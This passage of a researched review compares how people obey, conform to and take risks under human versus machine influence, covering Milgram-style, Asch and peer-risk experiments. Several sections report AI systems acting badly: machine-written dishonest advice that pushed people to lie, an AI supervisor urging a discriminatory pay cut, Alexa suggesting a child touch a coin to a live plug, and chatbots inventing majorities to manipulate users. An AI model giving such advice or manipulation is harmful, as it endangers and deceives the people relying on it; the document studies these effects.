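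Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who received no advice averaged 3.98, so some were already lying. Participants who did not know who had written the advice averaged 4.59 after dishonest advice from the AI and 4.58 after dishonest advice from a person. Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference, with an average of 4.61. Encouragement to be honest had no significant effect, whether it came from the AI or a person.

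The results differ slightly for the share of people who reported a six, which was 21% without advice, 32% after dishonest AI advice and 39% after dishonest human advice. The AI advice raised the share by about 12 points and the human advice by about 18. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but the experiment does not rule out that human advice was more effective at producing the most profitable lie.

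Leib and colleagues deliberately made the human and machine advice similar by training GPT-J on the human advice and keeping only clear, coherent texts from both sources. Participants who guessed the source were right half the time, no better than chance. The experiment therefore tests whether people discount advice because a machine wrote it. It does not show whether a modern chatbot in conversation would persuade them more than a person would. The lie was also tempting, because it earned the participant money at only the researchers' expense.

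One of its findings bears on Milgram's idea that people obey more easily when they can hand responsibility to somebody else. Participants who knew the source of their advice rated who was responsible for their report, on a scale from 0 (only themselves) to 100 (only the adviser). The average was 28 for the AI and 27 for the person, so participants kept most of the responsibility but were about as willing to share it with a program as with a person.

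### Less compliance with machines

Four experiments with 1,701 people in total tested how people respond when a supervisor tells them to treat a single parent unfairly. In the first, participants played a human resources officer at a company that had to cut salaries. They read about Jamie Williams, an employee raising a two-year-old alone, and proposed a pay cut of up to $5,000. Their supervisor then told them to cut Jamie's pay by $4,151, on the grounds that single parents are absent more often. The supervisor was an experienced human specialist for half of the participants and an AI program called CompNet for the rest.

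The researchers measured how far people moved from their own first figure towards the supervisor's. A score of 0 means they did not move, and 1 means they adopted the supervisor's figure. The average was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. Someone who first proposed $1,000 would on average have ended near $1,980 after the human's instruction and near $1,760 after the AI's.

In the last of the four experiments, participants believed they were setting a real partner's bonus. The supervisor, either a human or an AI, told them to recommend only 8 cents, saying that single parents of young children are tired and distracted. The scores were 0.40 for the human and 0.29 for the AI. People thus resisted the AI more, including when the money seemed real, but the AI still moved them more than a quarter of the way towards an unfair decision.

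Experiments with boring work have found wider gaps. At the University of Manitoba, participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked, but if they tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue with a series of prods modelled on Milgram's. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) reported in *Placing robots in positions of authority* that people obeyed a robot less than a human experimenter. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), an article by two of the researchers, 86% continued to the end when the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, compared with 46% when it was a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice.

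*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to other machines. A disc-shaped robot kept 38% of people working to the end, and a computer server with lights and sound kept 50%. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body. But one round of these experiments had only 32 people across three machines, far too few to distinguish a rate of 38% from one of 50%.

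*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap in a Polish version of the file task, where 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a person. An experiment needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The robot that ordered shocks could therefore have had the same disadvantage, and a test with 20 people would have been unlikely to detect it.

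Participants who worked under the robot also did less. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that they renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 under the human. A person who keeps working, but slowly, still counts as obedient, so the compliance rate can miss part of the resistance.

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how long people continued a task after they first wanted to stop. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, and a "coach" urged them to continue each of the first four times they asked to move on. In the first study, 60 civilians practised for another 21.5 minutes on average with a human coach, but just under 10 minutes with a Nao robot or a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner with a camera added on top. The second study used 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, whose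 training stresses obedience. They practised for another 27.6 minutes with the human coach and between 8 and 11 minutes with three different robots, so military training did not seem to make people more obedient to robots.

These gaps are too large to be chance, but the difference between a person and a machine does not fully explain them. The human coach in the second study was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants were in their first year. In an institution built on rank, this gave her a seniority that the robots lacked. The study also had no group that practised without a coach. Some people might have continued for several minutes anyway because they expected a test and wanted to pass it, so the robots' added effect could be well below 10 minutes.

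### Why the results differ

The table sets the experiments side by side and adds who paid for compliance.

| What people did | Who bore the cost | Result with machine | Result with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave ten shocks | Another person, as they believed | 90% | 90% |
| Waited while coins vanished | Themselves | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Reported a six after dishonest advice | The researchers | 32% | 39% |
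| Cut a single parent's pay or bonus | Another person, imagined or believed real | Moved 24–29% of the way | Moved 26–42% of the way |
| Renamed files in Manitoba | Themselves | 38–50% | 86% |
| Renamed files in Poland | Themselves | 63% | 75% |
| Went on practising | Themselves | 8–11 minutes | 22–28 minutes |

Many people dislike leaving moral decisions to machines, but the experiments did not find that people resist a machine mainly when it tells them to hurt somebody else. The gaps between responses to people and to machines were widest in tasks that took up only the participants' own time. The shock experiment found no gap, though it was too small to rule one out. None of the experiments in the table asked people to risk their own health. Participants faced only boredom or a cost of $1.20, so the experiments are a poor guide to whether someone would take a dangerous dose of a medicine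 on a chatbot's advice.

Whether the source keeps pressing seems to matter more. In the coin and die experiments, people read one message and then decided alone, so a human source had no chance to make refusal awkward. In the file and radar experiments, the human was there to argue each time a participant tried to stop. This fits the explanation of Milgram's results that emphasizes people's dread of confrontation. If people comply partly to avoid offending someone, a machine should exert less pressure. The pay-cut experiments fit less well, because the human supervisor had an advantage over the machine despite communicating through text or a recorded voice. But in the first three experiments, the written description gave that supervisor power over the participant's promotion, and people may have found it hard to imagine a program holding a grudge.

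#### Presence in the room

Physical presence clearly matters when the authority is human. Dolinski tested 40 people in each of four conditions and found that they obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room. The evidence is weaker for machines. Haring and colleagues used human and robot coaches, some sitting beside the participant and others appearing on live video. Across both kinds of coach, people practised for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on a screen. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand.

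If humans have an advantage over machines because they are physically present, it should shrink when the human is also on a screen. In one experiment, an animated character or a human on video chat told people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse, and about 45% did them all in either case. Haring and colleagues found no sign that video removed the human's lead, but they had only ten people in each combination of coach and setting, so they could easily have missed such an effect.

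#### Perceived mind

Perceived mind is how much people think another being can plan, reason and feel. The pay-cut researchers thought it explained their results. Participants thought the AI had less mind than the human, and those who thought their supervisor had more mind complied more. This correlation could have other explanations, so the researchers then varied how much mind the supervisors seemed to have.

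Making the AI seem more human did not increase compliance. In the second experiment, one version of the AI had a human name and voice and supposedly experienced emotions. Participants credited it with more mind than a mechanical-sounding version, but both scored 0.27 for compliance, against 0.37 for the human. Compliance did vary with how much mind the human seemed to have. In the third experiment, a human supervisor known for strong empathy and advanced planning scored 0.42, while one who struggled to plan ahead or feel compassion scored 0.26, about the same as the AI at 0.27. But people may have complied less with the second supervisor because he sounded like a bad manager. Perceived mind may therefore partly explain why people complied less with the AI than with the human, but the experiments do not show that a chatbot would gain authority by appearing to have feelings.

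An older account predicts that people will treat machines much like other people. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that "computers are social actors". They argued that people automatically apply social rules to a machine that uses language or fills a human role, even though they know it is a machine. People can be polite to a computer, for example, without believing that it has feelings. Applied to obedience, the account implies that a robot's "please continue" creates some of the pressure it would if a person said it.

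The Manitoba participants behaved as the account predicts. Many argued with the robot, offered it compromises and then went back to work, some even though they suspected it was broken. But people can respond socially to a robot and still respond less strongly than they would to a person, as the gap between 46% and 86% shows. A more humanlike body did not reliably strengthen the response. In the radar experiments, people practised no longer for the Nao than for a converted vacuum cleaner. Both robots used the same synthetic voice, so speech may have triggered whatever social response there was.

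The coin experiment shows that people can follow a machine's rule as often as a person's without treating the machine as a person. Suri and colleagues asked participants whether they had experienced the rule as coming from a real person. On a five-point scale, those with a human rule setter averaged 3.43 and those with ChatGPT averaged 2.45, but both groups followed the rule equally often.

#### Closeness to the source

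Participants in the coin experiment also felt less close to ChatGPT (an average of 3.9 on an 11-point scale) than to a fellow user (5.7). If closeness strongly affected compliance, more people should have followed the human's rule than ChatGPT's. Within the ChatGPT group, 66.8% of the half who felt closer to it followed the rule, compared with 61.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

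Closeness did predict what people committed to doing in a follow-up task. For each possible share of others obeying, participants said whether they would obey too, knowing that their answers might determine their pay. If at most a fifth of others obeyed, 52% of those who felt closer to ChatGPT chose to obey, compared with 36% of the rest. The same pattern appeared with the human rule setter. However, Suri and colleagues did not vary closeness, and they measured it after the decisions. People who like following rules might also report feeling closer to whoever sets the rules. Participants also did not spend the experiment talking to ChatGPT, so their closeness scores may be much lower than those of someone who has confided in it for months.

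#### The human experimenter behind the robot

In each of these laboratory experiments, a researcher invited the participants, paid them and put the robot in charge, so obeying the robot was also a way of cooperating with the researcher. The Manitoba team, in a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, suggests that participants may shift the authority from the robot to a person. Haring and colleagues likewise describe the experimenter as the "true" authority and the coaches as having only delegated authority.

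Such backing may also have mattered in Milgram's laboratory, where more people obeyed a confederate the experimenter had put in charge than one who only proposed higher shocks. A laboratory robot resembles the confederate put in charge, so its compliance rates probably overstate how many people would obey it without an experimenter's backing. Giving a robot authority does not automatically make it more persuasive. *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, a University of Toronto paper, describes a robot that influenced 32 volunteers more as a peer than as an authority.

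A person using a chatbot at home has no experimenter to please, but may assume that a large company has checked what its product tells people about medicines. In that case, the chatbot's authority would also come partly from humans. To separate the machine's influence from that of the people behind it, researchers would need to have a machine give an instruction that participants could see the researchers had not approved.

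### Following a robot in a simulated fire

In the experiments with tedious work, the robot stood in the way of what people wanted to do. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology instead studied people who needed guidance. Their paper, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), describes how a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led a total of 42 volunteers to a conference room, where they completed a survey. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

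In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot during the emergency, although it had just guided half of them badly on the way to the room. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion who would follow it starts at about 87%. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down, but they still followed it once the alarm sounded. Participants began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

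The study had no group without a guide, so the guide's effect is uncertain. It was probably large, because people leaving a burning building tend to prefer the way they came in, and few would have chosen an unfamiliar exit on their own. However, the researchers did not test a human guide, who might have done just as well. Some volunteers may also have guessed that a university would not leave them in a real fire.

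The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Trust in its knowledge explains the result at least as well. Most participants seem to have followed it without the inner conflict that obedience involves. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said people appear to believe that such systems know more than they actually do. When he presented later work, he still held that people rely on robots too much in emergencies (Wagner, 2024, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*).

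This experiment comes closer than the other robot experiments to the situation of a frightened patient who asks a chatbot what to do. The participants had reason to think they were in danger, and the machine seemed to have an answer. They could also see a marked exit, whereas a patient may have no comparable way to check the advice. The difficulty robots had in keeping people renaming files therefore does not show that machines have little influence over people who come to them for help.

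## Conformity to a group

A group can change what a person does without giving orders or advice. In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how strong this influence is when the group is obviously wrong. He had students judge the lengths of lines, a task almost nobody gets wrong alone, after hearing other students all give the same wrong answer.

### Asch's line experiments

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated seven to nine male students in a classroom. All but one were confederates of the experimenter. Asch showed the group 18 pairs of cards. In each pair, one card had a single vertical line and the other had three lines, one of which was the same length as the single line. The students took turns calling out the number of the matching line. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

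On six of the 18 trials the confederates answered correctly, which made them seem trustworthy. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all chose the same wrong line, which was roughly 2 to 4.5 centimetres longer or shorter than the correct one. Asch told them not to argue with the participant, look directly at him or act surprised by his answers.

The 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, was wrong 0.7% of the time. When the confederates were right, the participants made only three errors in 738 answers, so nervousness about speaking in public does not explain the difference.

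Participants varied widely in how often they gave wrong answers on the 12 critical trials. Twenty-nine (24%) never did, six did every time, and the median was three. In a version with 36 critical trials, the error rate was 37.6% and changed little after the first trial.

### Evidence and disapproval

Psychologists usually explain conformity by two mechanisms, which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished in 1955. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) describes them as informational influence, where people take others' answers as evidence about what is true, and normative influence, where they go along because the group can reward or punish them, for example with approval or ridicule.

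Asch's participants gave both kinds of reason. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) summarises interviews in which some said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Others thought their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. A few said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results, which is a wish to please the researcher rather than the group.

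If people conform to avoid disapproval, they should conform less when the group can't hear their answers. Asch told 14 participants that they had arrived too late to join in and should write their answers down. They were wrong on 12.5% of critical trials, about a third of the usual rate. Writing the answers down didn't remove all social pressure, because all except one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's. If it had, the lower rate would mean that disapproval accounted for about two-thirds of the effect.

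Later studies have not clearly confirmed that conformity differs between public and private answers. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments and found no significant difference between the two, although only 14 of the experiments kept the participant's answer private from the group. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out two weaknesses in the usual comparison. Researchers compare different people instead of testing the same person both ways, and in the private condition the participant writes while everyone else speaks aloud, which may affect the answers.

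Asch also varied the number of people who disagreed with the participant:

| Opponents | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 0.7% |
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

The second and third opponents increased conformity more than the first. If participants had treated the others purely as evidence, the first should have mattered most, since each further opponent mostly repeats the same information. The result fits normative influence better, because people often disagree with one other person but find it awkward to disagree with several. Asch's own explanation was closer to informational influence. In his account, a participant can dismiss one person's judgement as odd, but three people who agree look like a fair sample of what anyone would see.

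The exact figures are also uncertain, as Bond found that Asch reported the size of the largest group as 16 in one place and 10 to 15 in another. In Bond's analysis of 125 experiments, people who answered aloud, face to face with the group, conformed about equally against three opponents or seven.

The majority's unanimity mattered more than its size. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Such an ally provides both evidence for the correct answer and company in disagreeing, so Asch also tested dissenters who were wrong. In one version, the dissenter chose a line even further from the right length than the majority's, and participants were still wrong only 9% of the time. This dissenter gave them no evidence for the correct answer, which suggests that they mainly needed company in disagreeing. However, he also made the majority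 less convincing by showing that people could disagree about the lines. Similarly, few people in Milgram's obedience experiments continued after two fellow teachers had refused.

### Replications, payment and political opinions

Bond and Smith combined experiments from 17 countries, with a total of 4,627 participants. On average, people gave the group's wrong answer 29% of the time. Strict replications of Asch's procedure averaged 25%, lower than his 36.8%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in collectivist countries, where people tend to put the goals of their family or group before their own.

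The evidence on culture is limited, despite the number of countries studied. Ninety-seven of the 133 experiments took place in the United States, and ten countries had only one each. Bond and Smith also took each country's values from separate surveys, so they did not know whether the participants who conformed were the ones who held collectivist values.

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with five confederates and 202 participants recruited at the University of Bern. Participants who were paid only a fixed fee gave the wrong answer on 33% of critical trials, compared with 25% for those who earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer. Some of the conformity in Asch's experiments may therefore reflect how little the answers mattered to participants, but most of the conformity remained when correct answers earned a small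 payment.

Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more independent. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, Robert Baron and colleagues used pictures to test 90 people as eyewitnesses, with a $20 prize for the most accurate. The prize cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. People who badly want to be right may trust their own eyes when they can see clearly and rely on others when they can't. Someone making a frightening medical decision usually can't judge the options clearly, so they may also rely more on others.

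Franzen and Mader also asked the participants five political questions after the confederates had answered them. The share of participants who said that trade unions should have more power was 72% when the group had said so and 29% when the group had said they should not. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. This figure is not comparable to the result for lines, although Franzen and Mader treat the two as close, because it compares people who heard opposite answers and no participants answered alone. If both groups had equal influence, each shifted answers by about 19 points. The participants also answered aloud, so some may have hidden their real opinions.

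### Whether textbooks overstate conformity

Nearly two-thirds of the answers on Asch's critical trials were correct, and Asch stressed that people can resist a group. Textbooks mostly emphasize conformity. The Psychologist reports that Richard Griggs examined 20 recent textbooks and found that 14 gave the share of answers that followed the group, while only one gave the larger share that did not. Sixteen mentioned that about 75% of participants gave in at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied the group at least once.

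The group had a large effect in Asch's experiments, even though textbooks have given students a one-sided picture of it. It reduced the share of correct answers from more than 99% to 63%. The effect looks even larger when counting people instead of answers, since 76% of participants gave at least one wrong answer on the critical trials, compared with 5% of the control group. For a dangerous act, the count of people can be more relevant, because giving in once may be enough to cause harm. Naming the wrong line harmed nobody, so Asch's results do not show how many of the same students would have joined the group in a dangerous act.

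### Groups of robots

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated Asch's experiment with 60 adults. Twenty answered alone, 20 sat with three human confederates and 20 sat with three small humanoid robots. The human confederates made participants significantly less accurate on the critical trials, and 83% of the wrong answers matched the group's. The robots had no detectable effect, though with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

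The team then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at their school. When the robots were wrong, the children who sat with them were less accurate than those who answered alone. Of their wrong answers, 74% matched the robots', compared with about half if they had guessed between the two wrong lines. When the robots were right, the children who sat with them were no less accurate than those who answered alone, so distraction probably doesn't explain the errors.

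Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the adult who had put the robots there. They also did not test children with human peers, because children are hard to train as confederates. The study therefore shows that robots can influence children, but not whether robots influence them as strongly as other children would.

Later research suggests why the adults resisted. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students who met a robot that gave a wrong answer in mathematics, reviews experiments that tried to separate the pressure to fit in from the use of others' answers as evidence. It reports that the pressure was stronger from humans, but people took answers as evidence to a similar degree whether they came from computers, robots or humans. Adults judging lines can easily see the right answer and don't need others' answers as evidence. Only the pressure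 to fit in could sway them, and they may not care what a robot thinks of them.

The findings are not fully consistent. An experiment by Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues found that robots did not influence adults even when the lines were hard to judge. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) contrasts this with one by Nicole Salomons and colleagues in which people did conform to a group of robots, and suggests that conformity depends on the setup and the quality of the interaction.

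### Groups of chatbots

A company can easily put several chatbots into one conversation, and they can all agree against the user. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes mixed findings on whether this creates pressure to conform. In some studies, several chatbot personas that shared the participants' identity encouraged them to do things such as donate, apparently through a sense of belonging. Another study found that people treated the chatbots as search tools and did not regard agreement among them as a sign of reliability. That study covered social issues with no correct answer, so it provides little evidence about medical or factual questions.

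*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studies majorities and dissenters in a group chat with three AI agents. In one condition, all three oppose the participant throughout. In another, one opposes and two support the participant. In the third, one opposes the participant at first and the other two gradually join it. Asch tried a similar sequence with human confederates, who abandoned the correct answer one at a time. His participants almost always stayed independent while anyone still agreed with them, and conformed much more once they were alone.

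Agreement among chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, because the chatbots may all run on the same model and share its mistakes. People sometimes allow for this kind of dependence. Bond cites a 1977 experiment by David Wilder in which people influenced others less when they seemed to belong to one discussion group than when they seemed to be separate individuals. Giving chatbots different names and personalities could hide that they share a model.

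*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups that mixed people and AI agents. Participants were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, and more willing if the wording was close to the group's norm. As the share of agents rose, the group's wordings became more alike, which strengthened the pressure to conform. People may therefore distrust each AI agent and still follow a norm that agents largely created. But participants guessed who was an AI and rated their willingness afterwards, so some may have attributed wordings to an AI because they disliked them.

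### What a single chatbot can supply

A chatbot in a private conversation has no visible majority behind it. In Asch's experiment, participants who faced a single opponent answered wrongly only 3.6% of the time. A user who disagrees with a chatbot also loses no standing with friends. One chatbot should therefore create little pressure to conform on a question as easy as the length of a line.

A chatbot can make claims about what other people do. A patient who reads that most people stop a medicine without trouble may take the claim as evidence, even with no group present. In an online experiment by Franzen and Mader, 391 people answered trivia questions while a screen showed the most popular answer. They followed it more often when they could earn money for being right, which suggests that they were using it as evidence. A chatbot's user often can't check a claim about what most people do,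 and if the chatbot has invented the majority, the appeal to it is manipulation.

A chatbot can also act as the dissenting ally. Suppose a woman's doctor, husband and friends all tell her to keep taking her heart medicine, but a chatbot says she is right to want to stop. An ally usually helped people in Asch's experiments because the majority was wrong. Here the majority is right, so the same support could free her to make a dangerous mistake. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority made people less likely to conform, which suggests that an ally does not have to be correct to have this effect. A chatbot can also protect people in this role, for example by telling a teenager that a pill is dangerous when his friends all want him to take it.

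A chatbot might help fewer people resist a group than Asch's allies did, because those allies were people in the same room. But it might not need to be present when they decide. When an ally left halfway through, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, participants made more errors afterwards, but fewer than when he stayed and joined the majority. Participants generally felt warmly towards their ally and said he had given them confidence, yet they denied that he was the reason they had resisted the group. Chatbot users may be just as poor at judging how much a chatbot's support affected their decisions.

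## Dares and risk-taking in front of peers

A person who makes a dare openly asks someone to do something, usually in front of others, whereas Asch's confederates never asked anyone to agree with them. Suppose a boy's friends dare him to jump from a high wall into a river and will call him a coward if he refuses. The embarrassment of refusing is immediate and nearly certain, while injury from the jump is only possible, so he may find it hard to refuse even if he sees the danger.

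Conformity often adds to the pressure of a dare, which is harder to refuse when it comes from people who have already done the same thing. A dare usually endangers the person who accepts it, whereas participants following orders in Milgram's laboratory thought they were endangering someone else. Friends who dare a boy have no authority over him, and their influence depends on how much he wants their respect.

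Accepting a dare can also raise a person's standing. *Combined Effects of Social Exclusion and Social Rank Feedback on Risky Decision-Making* describes a view that adolescents take calculated risks to gain status and acceptance. On this view, an adolescent may judge the danger of a dare correctly and still decide that it is worth the risk. Dares can escalate too, since a stunt is less impressive once everyone has seen it. Purdue University (2018) compared online dares to film sequels, in which each one has to be more extreme than the last.

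### What children dare each other to do

Among the children Lewis and Lewis studied, eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old) reported peer pressure most often. As children got older, fewer of their dares risked injury and more took place at school. Among seventh- and eighth-graders, boys more often faced dares to commit violence, and girls more often faced dares to be sexually active.

About half of the dares were found to be dangerous or unhealthy, but this does not show how often children gave in. The true share may be lower, because children probably remember frightening dares better than silly ones.

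### Playing a driving game in front of friends

Researchers cannot dare teenagers to do something dangerous, so most experiments use games in which the worst outcome is losing points, time or a little money. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg reported the best-known one in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005). They randomly assigned 306 people in three age groups to complete two questionnaires and play a simulated driving game, either alone or with two people their own age. According to *The Teenage Brain*, a later summary from the same laboratory, the presence of peers doubled risky driving among early adolescents, whose average age was 14, raised it by about half among those around 19, and made no difference among adults.

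Chein, Albert and colleagues (2011), in *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking*, looked for the reason by scanning the brains of 14 adolescents, 14 young adults and 12 older adults as they drove along a straight virtual road with 20 intersections. Players earned money for finishing quickly. Whenever a light turned yellow, they could brake and lose a little time, or drive on and risk a crash that would delay them longer. Each person played two rounds alone and two while a pair of friends watched on a monitor in the next room.

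Only the adolescents took significantly more risks when their friends watched. They also showed more activity in the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, areas that help the brain predict and value rewards. Activity in areas linked to self-control did not change when friends were watching. Chein and colleagues concluded that friends make the possible rewards of a risk more tempting to adolescents, rather than weakening their self-control.

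This evidence is well known but thin. The difference between the age groups in risky driving was not statistically significant (p = 0.084), and the brain results for adolescents came from only 14 people. Besides watching, the friends spoke to the player over an intercom and said they had predicted how the player would do. The researchers had told them not to steer the player's choices, but a teenager could easily hear a prediction as a challenge.

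Steinberg told Scouting Magazine that the problem was peer presence rather than peer pressure (*How to harness the positive and negative powers of peer pressure*, 2016). If he was right, friends make teenagers reckless just by being there, and dares matter less than they seem to.

### Smaller effects in later research

*Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022) pooled 186 results from 53 research reports with more than 5,000 participants. Being watched by peers increased risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations on average. This means a typical adolescent with an audience takes more risks than about 56% of adolescents without one, compared with 50% if an audience had no effect. The increase was significant only when the peers also expressed a liking for risk.

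Results varied widely between studies. Given the variation the meta-analysis reports, the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so an audience sometimes makes adolescents more careful. Lorenz and Kray (2022), in *Explore with Me*, found this when 184 young people aged 8 to 18 played a gambling game while peers observed them virtually. *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making Only Present in Males?* used a driving game like Chein's with 327 Dutch adolescents and found no overall effect of having two peers present.

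Risk-taking depends more on what peers seem to want than on whether they are present. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, a review, concludes that young drivers take more risks with passengers only when they think the passengers expect aggressive driving. This fits the earlier finding in *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers* that risk-loving passengers had more influence when they told the driver what to do.

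If dares work through social standing, people who have just lost some of it should be easier to influence. *The Effect of Teenage Passengers on Simulated Risky Driving Among Teenagers* comes close to testing this. Teenagers experienced social exclusion and then drove a simulator with a passenger. They generally drove more riskily with a passenger who seemed to accept risk than with a passive one. But both groups had been excluded, so this comparison does not show that exclusion made them more open to influence.

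Adults may be more susceptible to peers than the early experiments implied. In *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, people gambled in private, while fictitious peers watched, or after receiving risky or safe advice. Adults followed the risky advice more than adolescents did. Age may therefore protect people from the effects of an audience but not from bad advice, which is the more relevant danger with a chatbot.

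### Online challenges

An online challenge is a dare to whoever sees it. Refusing is easy because nobody knows who has watched and scrolled on, but anyone who accepts can film the attempt and show it to a large audience. People have died attempting some of these challenges, while others hardly existed, and journalists have not been good at telling them apart.

#### The choking game

The choking game, in which young people seek a brief high from a lack of oxygen, predates social media. CDC's *Unintentional Strangulation Deaths from the "Choking Game" Among Youths Aged 6–19 Years* identified 82 probable deaths in the United States between 1995 and 2007. The average age was 13, and 71 of the victims were boys. Death certificates do not separate these deaths from other accidents, so CDC researchers searched newspapers and two awareness websites, excluding cases that looked like suicide.

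The ages of the dead suggest that most of these deaths were not misclassified suicides. The deaths peaked at age 13, whereas suicides by similar means rose steadily up to 19. The trend over time is much less reliable. The researchers found no more than three deaths in any year up to 2004, then 22 in 2005, 35 in 2006 and nine in the part of 2007 they covered. The game had been on national television, and the two websites had opened in 2005 and 2006, so the increase may partly reflect greater attention to such deaths. A campaign group counted 65 deaths in 2007 alone, according to CTV News' *Choking game has killed at least 82 kids in U.S*.

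Dares may have had little to do with the deaths themselves, since 67 of the 70 reported in enough detail happened when the young person was alone. Friends may have taught or first urged them to do it, in which case their influence lasted even without an audience. The news reports rarely mentioned the influence of peers, however.

Some parents also blame Google and TikTok, alleging that the companies failed to remove dangerous material, including videos of people strangling themselves. In June 2026 the companies asked a federal appeals court not to revive the parents' lawsuit, as reported in MediaPost's *Google And TikTok Battle 'Vigilante' Parents Over 'Choking Challenge' Videos* (2026).

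#### The Blue Whale scare

The Blue Whale challenge was supposedly a game in which a "curator" gave a teenager 50 tasks over 50 days, starting with harmless ones and ending with suicide. It became famous in May 2016, when the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta estimated that 130 children might have killed themselves because of online groups where the game took place.

*Blue Whale*, a BBC investigation (Adeane, 2019), found little support for this. Evgeny Berg, a journalist at the news site Meduza, traced the figure to the father of a girl who had died. The father had searched public sources for suicides he thought were connected with such groups. Galina Mursalieva, who wrote the original article, disputes this and says the figure rested on the conclusions of more than 200 parents. But by 2019 neither journalists nor police had proved that any suicide was linked to the groups.

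When the folklore researcher Alexandra Arkhipova and her colleagues entered the groups, they found that the curators were children aged 12 to 14 who were copying what they had read. Other members were waiting for a game that never began. A Russian court did sentence a 21-year-old man, Philipp Budeikin, to three years in prison after he pleaded guilty to inciting teenagers to suicide. He claimed to have invented the game, but all but one of the original 15 charges collapsed. His friends said he had posted shocking material to attract followers for his music.

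The groups existed, and some of their members were in distress. Depressed teenagers may have sought out places where others discussed suicide, so it is hard to separate cause from effect, as in the chatbot cases. Publicity about Blue Whale may also have made an imaginary danger partly real. European helpline workers told the Irish internet safety service Webwise that, even if Blue Whale began as a hoax, some people were exploiting the fear to push others into self-harm and dares.

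*Online Suicide Games* (2020) found no evidence that such games are real, though authorities around the world had issued warnings about them. The same happened with "Momo", a frightening figure who supposedly sent children orders and threats. Full Fact's *The “Momo challenge” is an online hoax fuelled by media coverage* found no firm evidence that any child had experienced the challenge as described.

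### Alexa and the penny challenge

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge, and it suggested touching a coin to a live electrical plug. The girl had been doing harmless physical challenges from a teacher on YouTube and wanted another, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Amazon's Alexa Tells 10-year-old Girl To Put Penny in Plug Socket*. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, overheard and shouted "No, Alexa, no!" Amazon said it had fixed the error as soon as it learned of it.

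The "penny challenge" had been circulating on TikTok and other platforms for about a year when Alexa suggested it to a 10-year-old, according to Mixmag's *Alexa told 10-year-old to put penny in a plug socket*. Alexa introduced the suggestion as something it had found on the web, according to Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl*.

Alexa suggested the task but put no social pressure on the girl. It would not have mocked her for refusing, and no other children were waiting to see what she did. However, a child who asks for a challenge has already partly agreed to do whatever the device suggests, and she may assume that a household device would not suggest something deadly. The incident is therefore closer to reckless advice than to a dare. Her mother stepped in, so nobody knows whether the girl would have tried it.

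### A robot that encouraged risk

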